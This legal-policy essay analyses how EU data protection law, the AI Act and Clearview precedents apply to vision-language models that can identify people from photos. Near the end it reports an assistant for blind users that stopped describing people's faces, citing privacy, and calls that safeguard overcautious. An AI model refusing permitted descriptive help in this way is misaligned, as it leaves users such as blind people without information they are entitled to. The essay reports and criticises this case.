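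Training photos can also be sensitive without being biometric, for example if a caption mentions an illness or a picture shows someone at prayer. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at collection, the Article 9 ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Read literally, this ruling would make almost any large scrape of captioned photos unlawful. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the draft guidelines are more lenient if the developer has concrete safeguards before, during and after training. That leniency is hard to reconcile with the Court's wording, and guidelines cannot overrule the Court.

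### Do the weights contain personal data?

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that large language models do not store personal data. A model receives the name "Mia Müller" as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights reflect how likely such fragments are to follow one another in a given context. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person, but the Commissioner considers that neither the fragments nor the relationships between them point to anyone in particular.

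Hamburg's data protection authority concludes that merely storing a language model is not processing personal data. In its view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. It also says that unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

Hamburg's data protection authority accepts that attacks can sometimes extract personal information from a language model. But the law counts only means of identification that are reasonably likely to be used, and the authority thinks these attacks take too much expertise and money to qualify. An attacker would also need the training data to check the results, and might be breaking German law.

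Five months later, the EDPB took a different view, saying that information from training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when it is encoded mathematically. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data directly from the weights, and of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant for every person concerned. If the developer's documentation does not show this, an authority can find that the developer has failed to meet its accountability duties.

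Several parts of this test count against an open-weight vision-language model that can name people:

- Celebrities have data protection rights too. The evidence from Bao and colleagues that Kimi-K3 and Qwen models recognise some public figures from their faces may therefore be enough, even without any results for private people.
- The EDPB expects a stricter assessment of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use, because an unknown number of people can try unknown methods on it.
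- Measures that change only a model's outputs may not stop someone from extracting data directly from the weights. Refusal training is an example.
- A model designed to provide personal data from its training can never be anonymous. Alibaba advertises Qwen3-VL's ability to recognise celebrities, so a regulator could argue that Qwen3-VL is such a model.

Hamburg's reasoning also works less well for faces than for text. Training on captioned photos can link a particular person's face to their name, which is the kind of targeted association Hamburg found missing from tokens. A user can extract the link with little effort by uploading a photo and asking a question, and anyone who already knows the person can check the answer without seeing the training data.

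A supporter of Hamburg's view could reply that the user supplies the face, the model generates a likely name as it would any other word, and the GDPR covers the answer anyway. This reply is reasonable for a hosted model, where a company is responsible for the answer, but much less convincing when the user runs the model at home.

The disagreement extends beyond these two bodies. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models store facts about people, and cites work in which researchers changed specific facts inside a model. That work challenges Hamburg's claim that nobody can adjust specific parameters without risking the whole model. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said when launching a consultation that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The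 Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely people are to use an identifying prompt in each application. On that approach, the same weights could contain personal data in a general chatbot but not in a tool that only inspects photos of machine parts.

Courts have reached opposite conclusions in copyright law about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training images. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning shows that a judge may accept that a model's weights contain specific content if a simple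 prompt can retrieve it.

On the current evidence, the EDPB's test is the better guide for an EU regulator. An open-weight model that reliably names even a few celebrities probably fails it. The developer would then need a legal basis for publishing the weights as well as for collecting the photos. A company using the weights would have to check, in proportion to the risk, whether the developer had trained the model unlawfully.

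The opinion did not examine whether the weights are *biometric* data, which is a separate and harder question. One could argue that they are, because they result from technical processing of faces and can allow a model to identify someone. But the weights combine information from millions of images and contain no separate record of anyone's face, and a developer may have trained the model only to describe pictures. If the weights were biometric data used for identification, the developer would also need an Article 9 exception. A regulator would take a considerable legal risk by relying only on the argument that the weights are biometric data.

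### What a model reveals about its training photos

Hintersdorf and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model can reveal whether someone was in its training data. In their test, first published in September 2022, they gave CLIP up to 30 photos of a person and a list of 1,000 names, and had it choose the best-matching name for each photo. They did this with 21 phrasings, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. They concluded that the person had been in the training data if, with at least one phrasing, CLIP chose the right name for more photos than any other name.

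The researchers first tested models trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images. The test correctly detected more than 69% of the people in the set, although each appeared fewer than 300 times. It flagged no one who was absent from the set, but the researchers had found only eight such people, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 31%.

A more controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers added captioned photos of 100 actors to Conceptual Captions, trained models on the combined set, and used 100 other actors for comparison. With 75 photos of each added actor, the test detected over 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the others. With one photo of each, it detected 24.9% in one model. The training set had only 2.8 million images, and one photo would probably have less effect on a model trained on hundreds of millions.

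Hamburg distinguishes such membership tests from extraction because they show that data were probably used in training, not that the model stores them. The distinction makes sense for tests that look only for statistical traces, but this test works because the model connects a face with the right name. It is still limited evidence of extraction. The tester must already know the name and put it on the list, so the test does not show that a stranger could learn it.

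The test may be more useful to the people in the photos. Someone who suspects that a developer trained a model on their pictures could use a positive result to support an access request or a complaint. A negative result would prove little, since the test misses many people whose photos are in the data.

### Changes under negotiation

Several EU bodies are reconsidering how far the definition of personal data extends. In *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025, the Court of Justice confirmed that pseudonymised data, which can be linked to a person only with additional information, are personal data in some circumstances. The EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation take a similar approach. As Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'*, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another under the guidelines, depending on what each could do with them. This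 could help a company that uses a model only inside a locked-down product. It is less likely to help a developer that publishes a model's weights, because some people who download the weights will have photos of people and a reason to identify them.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states rejected this and agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. Their position is not yet law. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it and the member states have to negotiate.

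The member states also want a new Article 88bis, which would allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), objects that companies' interests would then automatically outweigh people's rights. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reads the text as keeping the balancing test, because the new article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interests. That reading fits the wording better, though companies would cite the article as a sign that lawmakers favour AI training.

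For open-weight models, the proposal on sensitive data may be the more important one. KIberblick explains that training sets would be allowed to contain such data incidentally, but a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A company that hosts its model could try to do this with filters, but a developer that publishes weights cannot filter the answers when other people run the model. The developer might therefore be unable to comply if the weights contained sensitive data.

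### Answering a question about a photo

When someone uploads a photo of another person to a chatbot, the photo is personal data, and so is any name the model gives. A wrong name also counts, because the answer is still information about the person named. Hamburg's data protection authority agrees that the GDPR covers a chatbot's input and output.

The company that runs a consumer chatbot is probably a controller for this processing, because it decides what the service does with uploaded photos. A business customer that uses the model to check visitors' identities would be a controller too, and the company running the model might then be acting only on the customer's instructions. Clearview was a joint controller partly because it had chosen the purpose of the searches. Its case is only partly comparable, because the operator of a general chatbot leaves the purpose of each question largely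 to the user.

Legitimate interests could cover describing a photo, but naming someone from their face probably also requires an Article 9 exception. A user can give explicit consent for a photo of themselves, and a blind user's friends might agree to be recognised. But a stranger on a train has not consented, and has not "manifestly made public" the features a model computes from their face. A company that lets a hosted model name strangers from their faces would struggle to find a legal basis, unless an exemption such as the one for journalism applied.

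### Private users and the household exemption

The GDPR's exemption for "purely personal or household activity" probably covers someone who asks a model to identify a person in the background of a holiday photo and keeps the answer to themselves. But the Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. It denied the exemption to a woman who published information about fellow church volunteers on a public website (*Lindqvist*, 2003) and to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath (*Ryneš*, 2014). Someone who posts a stranger's name online would probably lose the exemption, and someone who walks around wearing camera glasses that name passers-by might too.

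Under Recital 18, the household exemption does not cover companies that provide the means of processing, such as a chatbot's operator. But if Hamburg is right, the GDPR binds nobody when a private user questions a local copy of a downloaded model, because the developer is not processing personal data and the user is exempt. If the EDPB is right, the developer remains responsible for having published weights that contain the link between face and name. Either way, the developer is responsible for how it collected the photos, but that does little to help someone a stranger has just identified.

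### Applying the Clearview decisions to a model developer

| What the regulators or tribunals found about Clearview | Does it apply to a model developer? |
|---|---|
| Photos of identifiable people are personal data, even on public websites | Yes. The developer copies the same kind of photo |
| The company that decides to collect them is a controller | Yes, including when it takes over a scraped dataset |
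| Clearview had no legal basis under Article 6 | The test applies, but the result may differ because the purpose does |
| Face embeddings are biometric data | Only when the features can identify people. Article 9 also requires that purpose |
| Photos are not exempt from Article 9 just because they are public | Yes, whenever Article 9 applies |
| Clearview had to inform people | Generally yes. The EDPB allows exceptions only under strict conditions |
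| People can demand access and erasure | Yes for stored photos; for weights, only if they contain personal data |
| Clearview needed an impact assessment | Probably, for large-scale scraping of photos |
| Clearview and its clients jointly control searches | Possibly for a hosted model, but not for searches on a downloaded copy |
| Clearview's processing is related to monitoring | Not for training alone. A tool sold for tracking people would be different |

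When a regulator assesses the legal basis, a developer that keeps names in its captions so that its model can recognise people is in a position closer to Clearview's than a developer that removes the names.

### Illinois and *Zellmer v. Meta*

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, the best-known US biometric law, is much narrower than the GDPR. It requires private companies to obtain written consent before collecting someone's biometric identifiers, and lets individuals sue. It covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry, but excludes photographs. A developer that only copies photos therefore does not breach BIPA, although it needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

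In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered what counts as a scan of face geometry. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him. To suggest whom users might tag, Facebook turned each face into a string of numbers called a face signature and compared it with stored templates of its users. The court disagreed with the lower court's view that BIPA did not protect non-users. Zellmer still lost, because the judges held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, and he had not refuted Meta's evidence that its face signatures could not.

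The ruling helps developers whose models compute features from a face only to describe a picture. It helps much less if the model also names the person, since the plaintiff could then show that the features identified them. Meta's argument may also be weaker now that Rubab and colleagues have used CLIP to name celebrities from face embeddings alone. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting Illinois law, which the Illinois courts could still read differently.

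## Deciding who is responsible under the AI Act

The AI Act's duties apply to whoever supplies or uses an AI system, so a developer can be responsible under the GDPR but not under the Act, or the other way round. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act bans practices rather than technologies. With a general-purpose vision-language model, the user usually chooses the practice, and the developer may never learn of it.

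### What the bans expect of a provider

In the Guidelines, the European Commission tells deployers not to use any AI system in a prohibited way and not to bypass the provider's safeguards. It also expects providers, including those of general-purpose systems, not to market a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. It expects them to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee, and to exclude prohibited uses in their terms of use.

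For the two biometric bans, this passage requires much less of a vision-language model's developer than it seems to. Read alone, it seems to make the developer responsible for preventing banned face recognition. But the Commission derives the provider's responsibility from the words "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which appear in every ban except the one on real-time remote biometric identification (RBI). That ban covers only use, so a company cannot breach it by selling a system, whatever the police later do with it.

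The ban on untargeted scraping covers providers, but the Commission counts it among the bans that concern a very specific purpose. For these bans, it accepts that a provider may have to rely mainly on instructions and restrictions on use. Its example is a general-purpose system that can infer emotions. The Act bans inferring emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and the provider may not know where a customer will use this feature or whether an exception applies. The provider can forbid the banned use in its terms, and it should act if it learns that a particular customer is ignoring them. It is more likely to learn this if it runs the system on its own platform, though the Commission does not want checks for misuse to become general monitoring of customers.

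A company that hosts a model should therefore respond if it discovers a customer using the model to fill a face database with scraped photos. A developer that has published its model's weights will rarely learn of such use.

Weights published on their own may also fall outside the passage, because Article 5's bans apply to AI systems and weights are only a model. A developer that publishes weights with a chat interface has arguably supplied a system, but one that publishes only the weights can claim that whoever adds the interface is the provider. This reading fits the Act's wording, although it places the fewest obligations on the developers with the least control over later use.

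The EU has since written a stricter rule for other kinds of harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. These can apply even if the provider never intended its system to produce such material, provided that the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals mention refusal training, data cleaning and output controls as possible safeguards.

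The Act has no such test for identifying people. A developer can argue that lawmakers could have added one in 2026 but did not. A regulator could reply that the Commission had already read a similar duty into the existing bans, and that lawmakers spelled it out only where they saw an urgent need. The developer has the better argument, because the new test is in the Act itself and expressly applies to only two bans.

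### Open-source releases and private users

Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this exclusion does not cover systems that are high-risk, fall under Article 5, or are subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. The licence therefore makes no difference to the ban on scraping faces indiscriminately into a searchable database, since a free program that does this harms the people in the photos as much as a paid one.

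The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. A student who posts a free face scraper as a hobby may not meet that definition, but a company that uses the scraper would still break the ban.

Article 2(10) exempts private users, but only from the obligations of deployers. The European Commission gives the example of someone who uses face recognition to control the entrance to their home. That person has no deployer duties, even if they have to send footage to the police. The company that sold the system still has all its duties as a provider because it put the product on the market, whatever the buyer's reasons for using it.

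The exclusion does not apply when someone regularly profits from the activity or does it as part of their work, as a freelance journalist might. It also does not apply to criminal activity, even if it earns no money. For example, a man who identifies a stranger to stalk her would lose the exclusion wherever stalking is a crime. According to the Commission, breaking data protection law does not by itself remove the exclusion, but that law still applies.

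### Turning a general-purpose system into a high-risk one

Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a security company that pays for access to a general assistant and resells it to shops as a tool for recognising banned customers takes on the provider's duties, such as risk management and technical documentation. If it starts from downloaded weights instead, it is a provider even without Article 25, because it has developed a system and supplied it under its own name.

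The assistant's original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, it must still help the new provider by sharing documentation, explaining known limitations and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25(4) is harder for developers of open-weight models to comply with. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of free open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how a developer could sign an agreement with every company that has downloaded its weights when it cannot identify many of those companies. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25.

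A general-purpose system may be high-risk without anyone repurposing it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose looking at everything a provider says about its product, including manuals, contracts and advertising. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose marketing promotes that use.

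Developers of vision-language models rarely mention biometric identification as a purpose. Under the draft's approach, this omission could put their assistants in the high-risk category, because comparing an uploaded face with a folder of named photos is both feasible and foreseeable. Developers will probably respond by clearly excluding biometric identification in all their materials. That would keep the assistants out of the high-risk category and release their providers from having to help companies that ignore the exclusion, so most of the responsibility would move to those companies.

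These rules, including Article 25, apply to biometric systems only from 2 December 2027.

### A hosted assistant asked who is in a photo

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a stranger to a company's chatbot and gets a name. The company is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. If the user is at work, the employer is the deployer. The company has the duties for high-risk systems only if the chatbot is a remote biometric identification (RBI) system, which depends on whether the model's weights count as a "reference database".

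Some face recognition networks store a gallery of known people in their weights, which strengthens the case for treating weights as a reference database. Developers can train a network to sort photos into a fixed set of known people. The last layer then typically contains one list of numbers, *w*ᵢ, for each person *i*. The network computes an embedding *e* from a new face, gives each person the score *s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *e*, and picks the highest. This compares the new face with a stored template for every known person. It should not matter legally whether those templates are in a weights file or a separate folder.

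The last layer of a vision-language model, by contrast, has a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, not for each person. Nobody can read a list of the people the model recognises from its weights, or remove one person's entry. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft high-risk guidelines mention a database of voice recordings and a list of approved fingerprints for opening a door. These examples also suggest separate records.

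The better reading is that a network trained to sort faces by person contains a reference database, but an ordinary vision-language model does not. On that reading, an assistant that names someone using only what it learned in training is not a remote biometric identification (RBI) system, so neither the bans nor the high-risk duties apply. The company still has duties under the AI Act for the model itself, and under the GDPR.

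The result changes if a business customer supplies a folder of named photos for comparison, because the folder is a reference database. If the assistant's provider excludes this use in its materials, a customer that builds a product around it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the materials don't exclude it, the Commission's draft would make the assistant's provider responsible. A tool that only checks whether a visitor is the person named on their pass is exempt, because Annex III leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

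### A hobbyist running downloaded weights

A hobbyist who asks the same question of an open-weight model on a home computer has no deployer duties, so the AI Act can help the person in the photo only if the developer violated it. The developer supplied a model, not a system that identifies people for customers, so the remaining possibility is that it broke the scraping ban during training. That would require the model's weights to count as a "facial recognition database" that the developer used AI tools to build from untargeted scraping of photos.

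A model's weights could arguably count as a facial recognition database, because the European Commission defines the term loosely. The Commission also wants untargeted scraping interpreted so that companies cannot get round the AI Act's ban. If weights could never be a database, a company could scrape a billion profile photos, train a network to produce the matching names and then delete the photos. It would escape the ban just by changing how it stores the information.

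However, the definition requires data organised for fast searching. Training does nearly the opposite, because it spreads information from many photos across the same weights. The Commission's narrow reading of the bans also favours the developer, since under it even the matches from a live web search may not form a database.

A court could accept both arguments by looking at what the developer built. A company that trained a network as a substitute for a gallery would probably be in breach, while the developer of a general-purpose model that learned some celebrities' faces along with dogs, bridges and handwriting probably would not. Alibaba's position is slightly worse because it advertises celebrity recognition, but that is still a small part of what Qwen3-VL does.

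On that reading, neither the hobbyist nor the developer has broken the AI Act's rules on identifying people, even if the hobbyist correctly names a private person. This is a gap, though it follows from the Act's design as a law about products.

The hobbyist's position is less certain if they write a program that scrapes strangers' faces into a private gallery. Article 2(10) exempts them only from deployer duties, and an individual who develops a system and puts it into service for their own use can be a provider. But a provider must also do this under their own name or trademark, a condition that does not fit a script on a personal laptop well. A regulator would probably have an easier case under data protection law, if the household exemption did not apply.

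### A firm that joins the weights to a scraped photo collection

If a start-up downloads the same weights, connects them to ten million named profile photos and sells shops a service that identifies their visitors, the start-up is the provider of that system and the shops are deployers. The photo collection is a database, so it no longer matters whether the weights are one too.

If the start-up collected the photos with an untargeted AI scraper and made them searchable by face, it has broken Article 5(1)(e). If it bought the photos from another company instead, it could argue that its own system never scraped anything, but that argument is weak if the two companies designed their products to work together. Hogan Lovells reports that, when classifying high-risk systems, the Commission wants to assess components that operate together as a single system, so that providers cannot avoid the rules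 by splitting up a product. A court could apply the same reasoning to the scraping ban, though this would be harder if the scraper's owner sold photos to anyone and did not know how the start-up would use them.

The service is also high-risk if it identifies people without their active involvement, even if the start-up collected the photos lawfully. Article 6(3) exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe preparatory work as tasks such as indexing files or supplying general background, and exclude systems that make a specific recommendation or evaluation. Telling a shop assistant "this is the customer you banned in March" is surely specific enough to be excluded, even if the assistant always looks at the match before acting. The exemption is also unavailable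 for profiling, which includes evaluating someone's behaviour, location or movements, so it would not cover a service that recorded which shops a person had visited in order to predict what they would do next.

The developer of the weights is not responsible for the scraping, because its model did not collect the photos and it did not build the database. Once the high-risk rules apply, the developer would have to deal with the start-up's request for a written agreement. If it had helped design the face search, or had sold the start-up a finished product for that purpose, its role would need a separate assessment.

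### Police running the weights on live CCTV

A police force installs the model on its own servers, gives it photos of 200 wanted people and connects it to cameras in a railway station. The system compares people with a reference database as they walk past, so this is real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in a public place. It is illegal unless one of the Act's exceptions applies and the force has followed the authorisation procedure.

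The force is the deployer. According to the European Commission, employees are not deployers when they follow their organisation's procedures and act under its control, and an organisation remains the deployer when contractors operate the system for it. The force is also the provider because it built the system itself.

The station's owner could also be covered if it runs the cameras for the police. In its draft high-risk guidelines, the European Commission says a company acts on behalf of a public authority if the authority delegates an activity to it or requests its help in specific cases. A company is not acting on the authority's behalf if it acts on its own initiative or to meet its own legal obligations.

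The police bear full responsibility under Article 5(1)(h), and the model's licence has little effect on this. A force cannot defend a banned use on the grounds that the licence allowed it, and the developer does not breach the ban by failing to prohibit that use in the licence.

The ban would not apply if officers had no watchlist and told the model to follow a man from camera to camera by his green rucksack alone, although they could learn almost as much about his movements.

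### Duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever systems people build with them. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's indicative criteria for such a model are training compute of 10²³ floating-point operations and the ability to generate language, images or audio. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 2 trillion tokens, so many fairly small open-weight models are covered.

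Article 53 requires their providers to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build systems with the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Article 53 does not require anyone to test whether a model can identify people. The public summary of training content could still help people find out whether a developer scraped a site where their photos appear, and help a data protection authority decide where to start investigating.

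Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, and open-source models are not exempt. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the ordinary threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models. EUbusiness reports that providers must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, without delay. They must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and other security threats.

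Whether these duties cover identifying people depends on what counts as a systemic risk. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can use to show compliance, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Identifying people is not one of them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they cannot ignore privacy. But they could still conclude that their model's ability to identify people is not a systemic risk.

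A regulator who disagreed could point out that a popular model reaches hundreds of millions of users and that losing anonymity in public affects a fundamental right. But the Act's definition requires a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Naming celebrities fits this poorly because models with only a few billion parameters can do it. Finding private people from a house front, a lanyard and a few web searches fits better, because the best hosted models located California photos considerably more precisely than the open-weight model in the same test, and advanced models are good at searching the web over many steps. A case for using Article 55 would therefore be stronger if it concerned agents that track people down rather than faces alone. It would also need a measured success rate for finding private people, which nobody has published.

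### Which authority acts

The Commission, through the AI Office, has exclusive responsibility for general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office and national authorities divide responsibility for supervising AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for certain systems since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 75*, these include systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or another company in the same group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but no general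 exception for biometric systems. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems and nearly all deployers.

| Subject of the complaint | Authority under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Published weights of a general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A developer's assistant built on its own model | AI Office |
| An unrelated company that uses the assistant at work | National authority |
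| A start-up's face search service built on another company's weights | National authority |
| Police use of face recognition on CCTV | National authority, which must be a data protection authority or meet similar standards of independence |
| A private user with a local copy | None, unless the user loses the personal exclusion |

A national authority that suspects that a developer's assistant breaks the Act cannot take over the case, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. If the authority suspects that another general-purpose system breaks the Act, and customers can use that system directly for a high-risk purpose, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate it. Data protection authorities keep their own powers, so they can investigate how a developer collected its training photos without waiting for the AI Office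 to reach a decision on the model.

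## Whether to restrict the ability or only its use

When a private user uses a downloaded model to identify a stranger, probably neither the user nor the developer breaks the AI Act's rules on identifying people. To close that gap, lawmakers could restrict the ability itself by stopping developers from releasing models that can identify people. They could instead restrict only its use by penalising people who identify strangers and companies that sell tools for doing so. The Clearview decisions support restricting the ability only if a general-purpose model resembles Clearview's service in the ways that mattered to the regulators.

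### Comparing a model with Clearview's service

| | Clearview's service | General-purpose model | Effect on the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identifying strangers for the police | Many tasks, most of which don't involve names | Weakens it |
| Reference gallery | Billions of photos, searchable by face | None, unless somebody adds one | Weakens it |
| People covered | Anyone with one public photo | Mostly well-known people, as far as tests show | Weakens it, for now |
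| Links to sources | Links to the pages where photos appeared | A name, often without evidence | Weakens it slightly |
| Error | Many candidates for a person to check | Often a single name, which may be wrong | Leaves it alone |
| Lawful uses | Mainly police investigations | Very many, but few need names | Weakens it, less than it seems to |
| Maker's control after release | Clearview runs every search | Similar for a hosted model, almost none for published weights | Leaves it alone for hosted models; strengthens the case for acting before weights are published |

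Purpose probably matters most. Both the CNIL and the Canadian commissioners objected to Clearview identifying large numbers of people for reasons unrelated to why their photos were online. A developer that advertises face recognition, as Alibaba does for celebrities, weakens its argument that its purpose is different from Clearview's.

The differences in gallery and coverage could disappear quickly. A customer can connect a model to a folder of named photos in an afternoon, and the Clearview precedent then applies to the customer's product. Coverage depends on the model's training data, and nobody has measured it for private people.

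Clearview's links lead to other information about a person online, and the Upper Tribunal's reasoning on monitoring relied on the file that such photos build up about someone. A name alone reveals less, but anyone can type it into a search engine, and a model with a web search tool can do that for them.

The main findings against Clearview concern collecting and indexing people's faces without a legal basis, so they would stand even if all its matches were correct. Errors are a separate reason for restricting a model. Someone comparing thumbnails of possible matches may notice that two faces differ, but a chatbot's user may see only a name stated confidently. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate.

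Only the lawful uses that require naming people count against restricting a model's ability to do so. Most of the lawful uses a developer can list, such as reading a menu or explaining a chart, don't require anyone's name.

A developer that has published a model's weights is less responsible for each later search than Clearview is for its own, because the developer doesn't run the searches. But the regulators' main remedies, stopping the service and deleting the data, only work if the company still controls both. With open weights, a regulator who wants an equally effective remedy has to act before release.

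### The case for restricting the ability

The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued for banning face recognition outright in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018). People in public are usually anonymous because it takes effort to find out who they are. Hartzog and Selinger thought face recognition removes this protection, and that consent or warrant rules would not restore it, because institutions would keep finding new uses for the technology.

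EU lawmakers have already accepted part of this argument. The European Commission's Guidelines say that untargeted scraping of faces denies people "the right to remain anonymous". The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the scraping ban applies to steps taken before anyone uses face recognition. The authorities can therefore act before anyone has identified a stranger. This is the best legal analogy for restricting a model's ability, although the ban covers only one way of creating that ability.

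One objection to restricting the ability is that anonymity disappears only when a tool can identify nearly everyone. A model that recognises footballers doesn't expose ordinary train passengers. Supporters of a restriction can answer that once a published model could identify those passengers, it would be too late to act.

Misuse is also hard to detect. People rarely find out that a stranger has identified them, and a model on a home computer leaves no record with its developer. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to the EU's rules on sexual deepfakes. They say the rules act only after the harm is done and depend on victims to find and report the images. They want the EU to regulate further upstream and to cover misuse of open-weight models. Their argument applies even more strongly to identification, because a deepfake victim at least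 has an image to find.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to open models, list this among those models' distinctive properties in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). If a hosted model turns out to name private people, its operator can change it the same day, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

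This argument has a limit, because models people have already downloaded will keep whatever ability they have. The benefit of restricting future releases therefore depends on how much better later models would otherwise be at naming private people.

### The case for restricting only use

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. By that standard, a model's memory for faces currently adds little for someone who wants to name a stranger. PimEyes can find a person online from a single photo, and the students behind I-XRAY used a face search service, not a model's memory.

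But the comparison assumes that face search services will remain available. European regulators are trying to stop at least one of them, and if they succeed, people will turn to the next best tool. A service can also close an abusive customer's account, as PimEyes did with the students', but nobody can cut off someone who runs a model locally. So while the marginal risk argument is a good reason not to treat today's models as an emergency, it is a poor reason to rule out limits permanently.

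The AI Act mostly restricts how the ability is used. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that responsibility under the Guidelines depends partly on who in the supply chain is best placed to prevent the harm. If a company adds a gallery to a general-purpose model, that company is usually the best placed.

In a discussion of sexual deepfakes, the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that a ban aimed at abusive systems could also affect legitimate open-source AI. It argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems, provided the systems do not explicitly facilitate the abuse. A ban on the ability to name people would create a similar problem. A large company could pay to test a model on thousands of faces before release, but a university group might decide not to publish its model.

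Researchers also need models that can identify people. Cohen and colleagues could trace how a model arrives at a name only because they had access to its internal values. The AI Act excludes research and development before a product reaches the market, which protects work inside a laboratory but doesn't clearly protect a laboratory that publishes its weights so that others can check the results. A restriction could allow approved researchers access, though that would favour well-connected institutions.

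Restricting only the use of the ability leaves the person in the photo with little protection against private users. That person would have to discover that someone had identified them, work out who did it and persuade the police or a court that it was stalking or harassment. This may be acceptable while models mostly recognise celebrities, but it would be much harder to defend if they recognised everyone.

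### Who needs a model to name people

Blind people have the most to lose from a badly designed restriction. Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing an assistant based on GPT-4V in March 2023. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, 16,000 blind and low-vision people were using the assistant by September and requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. They wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves.

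Most of those requests are for descriptions, which don't require a name, but an overcautious safeguard can block them anyway. In July 2023 the *New York Times* reported on Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand who had found the assistant's descriptions of people valuable. Then it stopped describing faces and told him they had been obscured for privacy reasons. He felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

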